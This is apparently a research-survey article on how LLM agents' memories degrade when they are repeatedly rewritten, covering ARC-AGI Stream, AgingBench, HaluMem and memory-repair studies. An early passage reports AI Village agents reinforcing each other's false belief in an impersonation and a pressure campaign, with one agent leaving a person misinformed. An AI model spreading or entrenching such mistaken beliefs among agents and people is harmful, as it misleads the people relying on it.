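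In 2026, a correction replaced the agents' widespread false belief that only administrators could publish web pages through their GitHub account. Opus 4.6 discovered the error, and an organiser confirmed it. Opus then spent hours correcting the claim throughout the agents' shared handbook, according to AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, which one of the agents writes.

The agents have also become more careful about asking people to trust them. In a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, they relied on official donation links and public receipts, though Kozobarich thinks they put too much effort into this and too little into finding donors. Their newer messages are hard to compare directly with the Heifer emails because agents now need the organisers' approval before contacting strangers. The drafts they submit for approval could still show whether newer models exaggerate less.

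False group memories still occur. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 reconstructed an episode from August 2026, when Opus 4.6 owed play money on the prediction market Manifold. Opus 4.5 relayed a request that Opus 4.6 send its whole balance to the lender. Opus 4.6 refused, but Opus 4.5 didn't update one of the people it had told. Meanwhile, GLM-5.2, whose job was to look after the agents' well-being, warned the group of a coordinated pressure campaign, and Opus 4.6 wrote in its memory that it should ignore all pressure over the loan.

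The next day Opus 4.5 found its own message, which contradicted the story the agents now shared. Opus 4.5 didn't remember sending it and suspected that somebody had impersonated it, and GLM-5.2 accepted this as further evidence of the campaign. This comes from a single viewer's report. The agents had some reason for suspicion, because somebody had broken into Opus 4.6's Manifold account the day before.

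## Lessons rewritten after every task: the ARC-AGI Stream experiment

Nobody can replay the events that the AI Village's agents wrote down, so it is hard to tell whether a bad memory came from a bad experience or a bad summary. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ruled out bad experience as a cause by giving models correct solutions to learn from. As the models kept rewriting their lessons, the memory often became less useful, and sometimes it was worse than having no memory.

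### How the loop works

The main experiment uses puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle consists of several pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change. Here the model writes the rule as a short program, which software checks by running it on other grids.

The researchers generated the puzzles from six families, which determine the shapes a rule applies to, and seven skills, which determine what the rule does to those shapes. One rule might recolour the shapes inside a rectangular frame, while another might draw a border around the largest shape. Because the researchers know each puzzle's family, they can tell when a lesson mixes up two families.

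The model first tries to solve a puzzle with its current memory in the context. It then looks at recent puzzles and their solutions and extracts a lesson about when and how to use a strategy. Next it rewrites the whole memory. It can keep old lessons, merge them or add new ones, but any lesson it leaves out is lost. The cycle then repeats with the next puzzle and the new memory. Several published memory systems also update after every task.

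In the central tests, the model received a correct solution to every puzzle, so any decline in its performance had to come from how it turned those solutions into lessons or how it used the lessons.

### Nineteen puzzles the model had already solved

GPT-5.4 solved 19 of the puzzles without any memory. The researchers then put the same 19 through the loop, updating the memory after each one. By the tenth round the model solved only 10 of them, or 52.6%. When it summarised all 19 at once, accuracy stayed at or near the ceiling, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the summary. (The paper's abstract says that the model "fails on 54%" of these puzzles, but the body gives about 54% as its accuracy.)

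After ten passes through a pool of 19 puzzles, the memory contained a single lesson, which was to treat the largest shape as a frame, keep only the shapes inside it, and hollow them out. On a new puzzle, where the rule was to erase every shape of one colour, GPT-5.4 followed this lesson and failed all ten test grids. Without the memory, it passed all ten with a very short program.

The gap was smaller when the researchers repeated the 19-puzzle test ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with a single summary and 55.8% with an update after each puzzle, so summarising everything at once also lowered accuracy. However, the researchers had picked these puzzles because the model had solved them, and some of those successes may have been lucky.

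A larger test, which gives better evidence, used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, again over ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the loop and 38.5% after ten passes. Choosing puzzles that the model did well on probably inflates the 58.5% figure, but it can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5%.

Average accuracy fell only slightly after one pass, but results on individual puzzles changed more. The model no longer solved 11 of the 33 puzzles in any of the ten runs. If it had an even chance of solving a puzzle, it would fail all ten runs only about once in a thousand times. Average accuracy was 55.1%, so it must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time. The memory had made the model more reliable on some puzzles and almost unable to solve others. After ten passes, it never solved 13 of the puzzles,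 and its accuracy on the rest was down to about 64%.

### How a lesson goes wrong

One cause is grouping the wrong experiences together. After a puzzle about keeping the shapes inside a frame, GPT-5.4 wrote a lesson that added looking outside the frame for a matching shape and using its colour to mark the centre of the shape inside. Those extra steps resemble rules from two other puzzle families, and no family combines them. The model could tell the families apart when it was free to choose what to keep, but its memory covered all six only after it had seen 568 examples.

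A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, one lesson was to use a lighter, fire or oven to change a substance's state, which works for boiling but not for freezing. When a model kept updating one memory across 15 ScienceWorld tasks, that memory gathered about five times as many overgeneralised lessons as memories started afresh for each task, based on a second model's ratings of the entries.

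The third problem is overfitting, in which a lesson describes the examples instead of the strategy behind them. When the researchers repeatedly used puzzles from a single family, accuracy held up on exact repeats but collapsed on slight variations. Similarly, one lesson from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, was meant for any task that involves heating an object and putting it somewhere, but it described putting a hot mug in a cabinet.

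Dylan Zhang's web article about the same research, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, describes a different example as overfitting. GPT-5-mini rewrote a lesson 50 times while seeing only one task, which was to recolour the largest object. The first version mentioned "max size", but the last referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute". This seems closer to the loss of conditions, since the lesson became vaguer rather than narrower.

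Some lessons were outright hallucinations. In a run where GPT-5.4 saw both failed and successful attempts, it described a rule for shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects", which none of the puzzles had. Several of the failed programs contained a line that erased the leftmost cell of a row, and the model had apparently mistaken this bug for a deliberate step. Two of the five lessons in the final memory were versions of the invented rule.

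Zhang argues that these failures have a common source. The model generates each rewrite partly from its own earlier text, so unusual details tend to drop out and the memory drifts towards what the model would typically write as a good lesson. Much the same happened in the chains of translations, where each version replaced the one before.

### Which part of the update does the damage

The researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change when it updated its memory after each puzzle. They then tested the model on new puzzles from the same families.

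| Memory | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons the model can reword | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons it can add or delete, but not reword | 64.0% |
| Lessons it can only add to, without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewording is the most damaging single step. Banning rewording raised accuracy by about 7 points, roughly the normal variation between runs. Hiding the old lessons as well added another 20 points, which suggests that flawed lessons had been distorting the new ones. This advantage disappeared when the model updated its memory only once every eight puzzles. Hiding the old lessons is also impractical, because the model can't avoid duplicates. With updates every eight puzzles, the memory held almost five times as many entries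 and eventually overran the context.

Updating less often also helped when the model could reword its lessons freely. Accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0% when it consolidated 32 at a time and 43.2% when it consolidated each one separately. With a larger batch, the model can compare more examples before deciding which belong together, and it has fewer chances to introduce errors because it rewrites its lessons less often.

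Context length doesn't explain the decline. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

Part of the damage came from the model relying too heavily on its memory. An automated search for better instructions raised the accuracy of a model with a badly degraded memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best instructions told the model to work from the puzzle's own examples first and to ignore any lesson that conflicted with its reasoning. Those examples had also been in the context under the old instructions, so the model already had the evidence it needed to reject a bad lesson.

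### Keeping the original episodes

The original solutions did better than any set of lessons in that test, and accuracy didn't decline as the solutions accumulated. On ALFWorld, the researchers compared records of past episodes with three published systems that turn such records into lessons. These are the average success rates over four repeats.

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
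| None | 51.6% | 50.5% |
| Records of all episodes | 91.1% | 81.9% |
| ACE | 75.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1% | 46.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1% | 48.2% |

Results were closer on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. ACE outscored the episode records with two of the four models, by 76% to 73% with Qwen3.5-27B (when it also had correct answers) and by 74% to 70% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A model had summarised each AppWorld episode once, so this comparison is between fixed summaries, rather than strictly raw logs, and lessons that keep changing.

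The researchers also let models choose whether to keep an episode, delete it or turn it into a lesson. The models filled their memories with episodes and wrote few lessons. When the solver could read only the lessons, it did no better than with no memory, while the episodes alone gave nearly all the benefit.

The benefit of letting models choose is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, choice doubled accuracy compared with forced consolidation, but averages over ten runs in the appendix show no consistent advantage. Models that could choose scored 49.0%, against 43.2% for forced consolidation, when they updated after every puzzle, but 39.8% against 47.8% when they updated after every eight. The appendix doesn't specify whether the solver in those runs could read the saved episodes, which might explain the difference.

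Original solutions have an advantage here because the new puzzles come from familiar families, so an old program may need only small changes. They can be less useful when the task changes more. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents moving to a different kind of task benefited more from general insights than from full records. In one case, an agent copied commands from an old record, and the commands didn't work in the new setting.

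### Agents in charge of their own memory

The researchers tested whether a capable agent would do better with full control over its memory. They used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, running on four models at their highest reasoning settings. The agents could inspect, revise and delete anything in their memories.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
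| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then fell, peaking between steps 32 and 128. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended 10 points below where they started, and GLM ended where it started. Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than half of its gain but still scored 8 points higher with its memory than without one.

Each score comes from 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's initial gain was a single puzzle. The highest of several noisy scores also tends to be partly luck, so some of each fall from the peak may be chance, though the 22-point falls are harder to explain that way. In total, the four models solved 84 of 200 puzzles without memory and 78 after 400 steps, so the experience had brought no overall benefit by the end.

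### Can better consolidation avoid the loss?

Crude rewriting methods may be at fault, and better software could replace them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE; Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already described a similar problem, in which a single rewrite shrank a memory from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the model achieved with no memory.

ACE stores lessons as separate items, each with a count of how often it helped or harmed, rather than rewriting the whole memory at once. A model proposes small additions or changes, and ordinary code merges them into the memory. On AppWorld, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.5% without access to correct answers. The agent could learn instead from whether its code worked.

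The quality of that feedback matters a great deal. On a task of labelling financial documents, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it learned without the correct answers, but raised it to 76.7% with them. On a second financial task, which involved calculations, ACE improved accuracy even without the answers.

Independent tests of ACE have given mixed results. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that ACE raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate on ALFWorld from 78.4% to 97.8%, and its average progress on ScienceWorld tasks from 66.9% to 91.9%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that ACE's score on AppWorld fell from its peak by 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini and by 10 with Claude Sonnet 5. A fall from a peak can never be negative, so chance alone can produce a small one. The small declines they report for some systems are therefore weak evidence of damage, but chance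 is unlikely to explain a drop of 50 points.

Zeng and colleagues also built Hippocam, a system that repeatedly summarises its history but keeps the original messages. If the agent needs a missing detail, it can open a summary and read the messages behind it. They tested Hippocam on 300 medical diagnosis tasks and 300 tasks that required choosing the right software tool. Accuracy kept improving in diagnosis and rose slightly in tool choice. Repeated consolidation therefore doesn't have to make an agent worse, at least over 300 tasks when it is given the correct answer after each one.

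*PraMem* (2026) also describes rewritten lessons that improved with practice. Its memory for predicting people's behaviour became more useful with each round, even after its length had levelled off and the system was mostly refining and correcting existing lessons.

Keeping the originals also lets an agent correct an old conclusion. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), a game-playing agent had identified an attacker as a "brute", a kind of enemy. The recorded death message named only a "Piglin", so the agent marked the identification as unconfirmed in its guide. If it had kept only the guide, it would have had nothing to check the claim against.

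### Why raw records can't grow for ever

Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that keeping every episode in the context won't work in the long term. In their padding tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens, or roughly 600 each. At that rate, a million-token context would fill up after about 1,600 puzzles.

The cost rises faster than the memory does, because the model rereads everything for each new task. If each record is B tokens long and the agent does N tasks, the total amount of memory it reads is

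B × N(N − 1)/2

tokens. For 1,600 puzzles at 600 tokens each, that comes to about 770 million.

Detailed lessons can run into the same limit. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, had to cap ACE's memory at 80,000 tokens when they ran it on Claude Haiku 4.5. Accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or declined as the memory approached the cap. Their alternative, GraphMemory, stores lessons in a network and retrieves only a small, related group for each task. It used 81% to 85% fewer tokens while building its memory. It was 3 to 4 points less accurate than ACE with Haiku and slightly more accurate with Qwen3.8-27B.

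The same approach could work for raw records. They can stay on disk, where storage is cheap, while the context holds only the few that seem relevant. The agent then depends on retrieval, because it can't correct anything with a record that the search misses.

A system could also delete records once it no longer needs them. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent's experience into the model's weights, then compares the updated model without its records to the old model with them. The system can delete the records for a skill only if that skill passes this test.

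## Ten memory systems followed over fifty sessions: AgingBench

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which tests how well memory systems retain plain facts, such as a membership number or the name of a shop, over 50 sessions. A personal assistant has to remember such facts more often than the puzzle-solving lessons followed in the ARC-AGI Stream experiment. The model's weights stay fixed, so any decline comes from the growing history and what the system does with it.

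### How the test works

A program generates timelines, each a series of dated conversations between one user and an assistant. The users include a project manager, a software developer and somebody who wants help with budgets and diet. Most of the conversation is ordinary talk, such as about meal plans. Short exchanges scattered through it contain the facts that the researchers will ask about later, and nothing marks these as important. In one, a user who wants to book a library study room mentions the membership number 46912.

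These facts all come up in the first eight sessions. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the researchers ask the same questions, such as "Can you remind me of the number for my library account?" They freeze the memory at each checkpoint, so a wrong answer never gets into it. The benchmark therefore measures how stored facts decay, not how one false answer leads to another.

Every answer is a name or a number, so a simple program can score it. To check that the questions were fair, Zhu and colleagues gave a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, the whole history, and it answered 99% of the questions correctly. In a separate check, the model flagged 3.7% of the questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

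The ten memory systems work in three ways:

- Plain retrieval stores every exchange word for word and searches the store when a question comes in. HippoRAG 2 also keeps the exchanges but adds an index of the people and things in them.
- Three systems keep a text short enough to place whole in the context. One is a notebook that the model edits after each session. Another is a summary that the model rewrites after each session. The third, called "Consolidating", keeps the latest session word for word and folds older ones into a summary.
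- A-Mem, MemoryOS, LightMem, SimpleMem and Mem0 use a model to extract or organise memories, then search the result.

The researchers ran these systems on six models, four from OpenAI and two from Anthropic's Haiku family. They didn't test the strongest current models. In each run, the same model maintains the memory and answers the probes. Most results are averages over 18 timelines.

### Four kinds of decline

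The simplest kind is losing facts in rewriting. Zhu and colleagues measure it as the share of early facts whose value no longer appears in memory at session 50. In one timeline, the user mentions being loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. GPT-6 Luna's summary recorded this, but as the summary grew, the line moved from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The summary had a word limit of 2% of the history, and the model kept exceeding it, so software cut off the end regardless of what it contained. By session 35, the brand was no longer in the summary.

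A fact can also stay in memory and become harder to find because similar facts crowd it out. The library user later mentions an uncle's membership number, 98723, and a cousin's, 55834. Each early fact has 12 such rivals. The measure is

crowding loss = accuracy at session 8 − accuracy at session 50

where each accuracy covers only the facts still in memory at that point.

The third kind is giving an outdated value as current. For example, one user keeps changing coworking spaces, and the agent makes this mistake if it names an earlier one. At session 50, the score is the share of revised items for which the agent gives a value other than the current one. As a control, the researchers ask about items that never change, such as the user's nutritionist.

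The last kind follows a change of model. At session 30 the researchers switched the model that rewrote the memory, then compared the result with an identical run without the switch. When GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost an extra 18% of the facts it had held at session 8. When Luna replaced GPT-4o mini, the loss was 21 percentage points smaller than without the switch. A change of model can therefore slow a decline as well as cause one, though both figures varied widely between timelines.

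### The same model with different memories

These are the results for six of the systems running on GPT-6 Luna.

| Memory system | Early facts missing | Crowding loss | Outdated values given | Extra loss after model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Notebook | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
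| MemoryOS | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

Plain retrieval can't lose anything, but it still became much less accurate as similar entries built up. Summarising lost more than half of the facts. SimpleMem did well on all four measures, so 50 sessions don't inevitably cause a decline of this size.

Low figures in the table don't always mean that a memory system worked well. Consolidating rarely gave outdated values, mainly because it had kept so few items, and an item missing from memory doesn't count as outdated. It also had almost nothing left to lose when the model changed. It is unclear why it kept so much less than the ordinary summary, since both used the same instructions and word limit.

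The 54% for plain retrieval comes from 50-session timelines in which each revised item has 24 versions, so the user changes coworking space about every second session. Zhu and colleagues deliberately packed 200 sessions' worth of competing material into 50. In a separate test over 200 sessions, they varied the number of versions and asked for the current one. Plain retrieval was right 97% of the time with six versions and 96% with ten, but only 53% with 20 and 32% with 30. One search returns about ten exchanges, so with ten versions or fewer, the model can see most or all of them and pick the latest by date. With 20, the search may miss the latest because it ranks exchanges by similarity to the question. Plain retrieval may work well for a fact that changes only a few times.

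Some questions are hard for a model even when the whole history is in its context. With 30 versions of a value, GPT-6 Luna named the current one 83% of the time but gave the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a system should store running values such as this count explicitly and update them as it goes.

### The same memory with different models

The next table shows the share of early facts that each model recalled correctly at session 50.

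| Model | Whole history in context | Plain retrieval | Notebook | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 58% | 19% | 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 44% | 18% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 62% | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 62% | 87% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 69% | 92% | 8% |

The notebook's performance depended heavily on the model. By session 50 it had lost 76% of the early facts with GPT-4o mini but only 9% with GPT-6 Luna, and Claude Haiku 5.5 could still answer 92% of the questions about them from its notes. Plain retrieval improved much less, and Consolidating was almost useless with every model. Memory drift therefore has no standard rate, and the error rate p in the simple model of accumulation applies only to a particular combination of memory system and model.

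With the notebook, GPT-4o mini recalled only 48% of the early facts at session 8, so many of its errors date from when it first wrote the notes rather than from later drift. Claude Haiku 5.5 with Consolidating did decline over time, from 91% to 8%.

Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) came to a less hopeful conclusion about stronger models in *MemFail*, a set of tests designed to break memory systems at particular stages. Giving Mem0, A-Mem, SimpleMem and StructMem a stronger internal model rarely helped and sometimes hurt. The results may differ partly because GPT-5 mini always answered the questions in MemFail, so a stronger model could improve only the memory. In AgingBench the stronger model also answers the questions. SimpleMem is also the only system in the AgingBench table that works quite like any of the four in MemFail.

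Their results do agree with AgingBench on the trade-off between storing information and retrieving it. Storing conversations word for word prevented errors in summarising but made it harder to retrieve several related facts at once. No system did best on every task.

### Why wrong answers looked well formed

When GPT-4o mini kept the notebook, it recorded VelvetEssence as a "store" instead of a brand. By session 12 the notebook also had a note about a neighbour who liked MoonAura cosmetics. When asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, the model answered "MoonAura". After session 24 it deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five. For two checkpoints it correctly said it had no information. After new notes about other people's cosmetics came in, it named a colleague's brand and later a college roommate's.

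Each wrong answer named a real brand from the conversations, so a reader who didn't know the user would have no reason to doubt it. A model that has lost a fact can still write fluently and recognise what sort of answer a question needs, so it can substitute something of the right sort if the memory still contains it. The instructions also required a bare name or number with no explanation, which may have kept the model from expressing doubts. The lost summary entry had a milder effect. After VelvetEssence disappeared, GPT-6 Luna abstained at three of the four remaining checkpoints and named a wrong brand at the other.

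Checking that an agent follows its rules may not expose the problem. In the first version of AgingBench, agents almost never openly broke a user's restrictions, but they became less accurate about what those restrictions were. The project page for *Your Agents Are Aging Too* gives the example of a user who is allergic to shellfish and later learns that squid and octopus are also unsafe. The agent remembers the original allergy but approves an order of calamari, saying that it contains no shellfish.

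The notebook example also shows a weakness in the benchmark's categories. A fact counts as still in memory if its value appears anywhere in the text. VelvetEssence was there at session 12, so the MoonAura answer counts towards crowding, though a bad rewrite had helped cause it. Such a check can also miss the loss of a condition attached to a fact. In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, a character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least eight out of ten. The stored memories mentioned the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold, so a check for the word "automatons" would have missed the error.

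### How to locate a fault

A wrong answer can arise when the system writes the memory, when it reads from it or when the model uses what it has read. AgingBench separates these by asking the same probes under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. The agent keeps its own memory store, but a perfect search finds everything in it that bears on the question.
3. The agent receives the relevant exchanges straight from the raw log, as if both writing and searching had been perfect.

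Suppose accuracy is 60% in normal operation, 75% with perfect search and 95% with perfect evidence from the log. (These figures are invented.) Then

reading error = 75 − 60 = 15 points

writing error = 95 − 75 = 20 points

use error = 100 − 95 = 5 points

and the three add up to the 40% of questions that the agent got wrong. Perfect search recovers 15 points, so the needed information was in the store and the agent didn't find it. Another 20 points come back only with the original exchanges, so the store must have lost or garbled something. In the last 5 points, the model had everything it needed and still answered wrongly.

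For the library question, the perfect search would return the user's number along with the uncle's and the cousin's, so the model would still have to choose. To learn how much of the use error comes from choosing, the researchers also ran a condition with only the right evidence. If accuracy then rose from 95% to 98%, 3 of the 5 points of error would come from confusing the answer with the other results.

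Plain retrieval stores the raw exchanges, so it should have no writing error, which makes it a useful check on the method. A notebook or summary has no search step to replace, so the researchers look for the right value in the text. They count a writing error if the value is missing and a reading error if it is present but the model overlooked it.

In one example, a user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while Alex's finance tracker, CoinWatch, works with StarlingBank. At session 50 the researchers asked seven systems, all running on GPT-6 Luna, which bank the user's app works with, and six answered StarlingBank.

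Plain retrieval had found the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank", but not the earlier one that explained what "it" was. With perfect search, plain retrieval, LightMem and MemoryOS all answered correctly. Mem0 still failed because it had stored the same sentence but nothing linking ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The summary and Consolidating had dropped ZephyrBank. All six systems gave the same wrong answer, but a better search would fix only three of them. Only the notebook had kept both apps with their owners and banks.

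This method probably underestimates the use error, because the third condition gives the model unusually tidy evidence. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the same evidence into the agent's normal context, the use error at session 50 rose from 2% to 20% for Mem0 and from 3% to 13% for the summary, but stayed at 2% for plain retrieval. Garbled memories can apparently mislead a model even when the correct exchange is in the same context.

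Other evidence also suggests that finding the right fact isn't enough. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 306 questions with all the necessary evidence in the context. It got 36 wrong, and for 16 of those, two judging models agreed that it had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human annotators assigned fewer errors to this cause, so 16 is probably an upper limit.

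The error sizes also depend on the order of the repairs. In the invented example, better writing might gain less than 20 points on its own, because the ordinary search could fail to find the improved entries. Zhu and colleagues accordingly treat the results as a guide to what to fix first. The method also needs a raw log and known answers, which the generated timelines supply. (Tracing a single error through a real agent's history is harder, and the next case deals with it.)

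### Invented memories and missed updates

AgingBench mostly measures forgetting, but a memory system can also store something that was never true. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in *HaluMem*, a benchmark first released in November 2025. They generated long conversations for 20 imaginary users and listed nearly 15,000 facts that a memory system should save or update. They then checked six systems at each stage, using GPT-4o as the judge.

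In one example, a user who used to dislike parrots has become fascinated by them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In another, the assistant wrongly refers to the user's friends as Linda and Mark. The user replies mentioning Linda and Joseph, but the system saves Mark, so the assistant will later read its own mistake as information about the user.

The conversations contain 2,648 false details of this second kind, which the assistant mentions and the user never confirms. In the standard version of the test, the five systems whose stored memories the researchers could inspect saved between 19% and 55% of these details.

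The overall accuracy of the memories these systems stored ranged from 32% to 62%. Accuracy was 86% to 92% for memories that matched a fact on the researchers' list, so most of the errors were in memories that didn't match. Mem0, for instance, stored 16,291 memories, of which 10,556 matched the list. Its published scores imply an accuracy of about 14% for the remaining 5,735. A system that saved less might be more accurate, but it could also miss more important facts.

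Updates failed differently, mostly by omission. All six systems missed between 37% and 94% of the updates they should have made, and made wrong updates in about 1% of cases or fewer. That rate is low partly because they made so few updates. Memobase got 5.2% of the updates right and 0.55% wrong, so about one in ten of the updates it made was wrong, compared with less than one in a hundred for MemOS.

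The systems gave wrong or invented answers to 15% to 30% of the questions that depended on these memories, and failed to answer another 18% to 35% because a memory was missing. Keeping more of the conversation helps with missing memories but can also preserve more of the assistant's mistakes, so forgetting and fabricating need different remedies. MemOS saved the largest share of the facts on the list (74%) and also the largest share of the false details (55%).

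A longer history also affected the systems differently. Chen and colleagues lengthened each user's conversations to about a million tokens by adding unrelated questions about history, science and mathematics. Mem0 then saved 3% of the listed facts, down from 43%, while MemOS saved 82%, up from 74%. MemOS gave the most correct answers with both the original and the longer conversations. Several of the benchmark's authors helped develop MemOS, so an independent comparison would be useful. All six systems date from 2025 or earlier.

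## An error planted in memory, and what a real log would have to show

HaluMem showed that memory systems often save the assistant's own mistakes. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the later effects of such mistakes by planting errors in conversations and following each one for 12 turns. In a working system, nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so tracing them depends on what the log contains.

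### Four versions of one conversation

An error in a reply can reach later replies through the system's memory or through what the user says next. If an assistant wrongly tells a user that a flight leaves on Friday, the system may save "Friday" to memory, or the user may believe it and ask for a hotel near the airport on Thursday night.

To separate these routes, the researchers built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, with a larger model playing the user. For turn 3 they wrote two versions of the assistant's reply, identical except for one statement, which was right in one and wrong in the other. They chose separately which version to give to the software that updates the memory and which to the simulated user.

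| Arm | Version the memory receives | Version the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Right | Right |
| Memory only | Wrong | Right |
| Question only | Right | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

The four arms share the same history up to turn 3 and then continue separately. If Y is the share of conversations in which the error appears at a given later turn, then

memory effect = Y(memory only) − Y(clean)

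question effect = Y(question only) − Y(clean)

total effect = Y(both) − Y(clean)

Subtracting the clean arm's error rate removes errors that the model would have made anyway. In an invented example, the error appears in 50% of memory-only conversations, 20% of question-only ones, 55% with both and 2% of clean ones. The memory effect is 48 points, the question effect 18 and the total effect 53. The two effects add up to 13 points more than the total because, in some conversations, either the memory or the question alone would have produced the error. In the real experiment, the two effects mostly overlapped in this way or simply added up.

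### Gone from the replies but still in memory

The error's influence on ordinary replies faded quickly. Between the first and the twelfth turn after the error, the total effect fell from 58 points to 4 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 64 points to 7 for OLMo3-7B.

Some of that fall may have occurred only because the conversation had moved on to other topics, so Xiao and colleagues also asked a direct question about the planted fact at each distance. One turn after the error, the total effect on these answers was 94 points for Qwen and 77 for OLMo, and it faded more slowly than the effect on ordinary replies. A direct question could therefore bring out errors that no longer appeared in the conversation. The memory route contributed more than the question route to these lasting effects.

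How long the error lasted also depended on the design of the memory. In the main set-up, the system rewrote a single memory after every turn, and the error gradually dropped out. When the system stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory for most of the conversation. Rewriting also lost many true facts in AgingBench.

Both models have only 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the wrong statement put the error into memory and the right one did not, which left 125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo. The results therefore show what happens once a system has saved an error, but they don't measure how often systems save one. A model judged whether each text contained the error. A second judging model agreed 92% of the time and found fewer errors overall, but the pattern was the same.

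### Repairing a memory

In a further test with Qwen, the researchers replaced the memory, the conversation history or both with the clean versions once, just before the third turn after the error. They then kept asking direct questions. The remaining error is the average amount by which wrong answers exceeded those in the clean arm.

| Repair | Remaining error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | – |
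| Question route | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Repairing both nearly restores the clean conversation, so one would expect a reduction close to 100% if these two routes carry almost all of the error.

A working system has no error-free control run to copy from, so its operator has to find the false entry and correct it. Even then, whatever the agent concluded from that entry may survive. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that summaries, cached outputs and saved skills can remain in use after somebody corrects their source.

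Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the damage with a simulated supply-chain assistant that stored facts and drew conclusions from them. After the researchers corrected a false fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly. Removing the conclusion as well raised this to 99.6%. Errors corrected later did more harm, because the assistant had had time to draw more conclusions from them.

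To find the conclusions that need repair after a fact is corrected, a system needs a record of what each conclusion rests on, though it may not need every link. Suppose a shipment can leave if either of two ports is open, and both are. Recording one port is enough, because the conclusion holds as long as that port stays open. If that port turns out to be closed, the system has to check both again. Chae and colleagues had a model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to about half of everything downstream of a corrected fact, including at least 95% of the conclusions that needed repair. The same number of links chosen at random led to only about two-thirds of those conclusions. Recording fewer links depends on conclusions having more support than they need, and they had little extra in a second test, where each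 fact led to the next.

An agent may also have acted on the error. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, traced a known faulty entry through the agent's claims, plans and tool calls, using records of which memories each step had read. Their method then redid only the affected steps that the failed answer needed. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a model decided what to repair. But the failure came back more often when the agent used the repaired memory again (26.6% against 12.1%). Correcting the answer a user complained about is therefore weaker evidence that the memory is sound than it seems.

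### What the log has to contain

Suppose an assistant's memory lists Ana's employer as Brightwater on day 1 and Northgate on day 60. Ana may have changed jobs, the assistant may have confused her with somebody else, or a person may have corrected an entry that was wrong from the start. The memory would contain the same two entries in all three cases. The table shows what we could not determine without each record.

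| Missing from the log | What nobody could then decide |
|---|---|
| Raw log | Whether anyone ever said that Ana works at Northgate |
| Every version of the memory | When the entry changed, and through what steps |
| Source of each entry | Whether it came from Ana, a web page or the assistant's own guess |
| Corrections and their dates | Whether a person fixed the entry or the agent changed it unprompted |
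| Model changes | Whether the entry changed when a new model took over |
| Fixed probes | Whether the agent still answers correctly from what it has stored |

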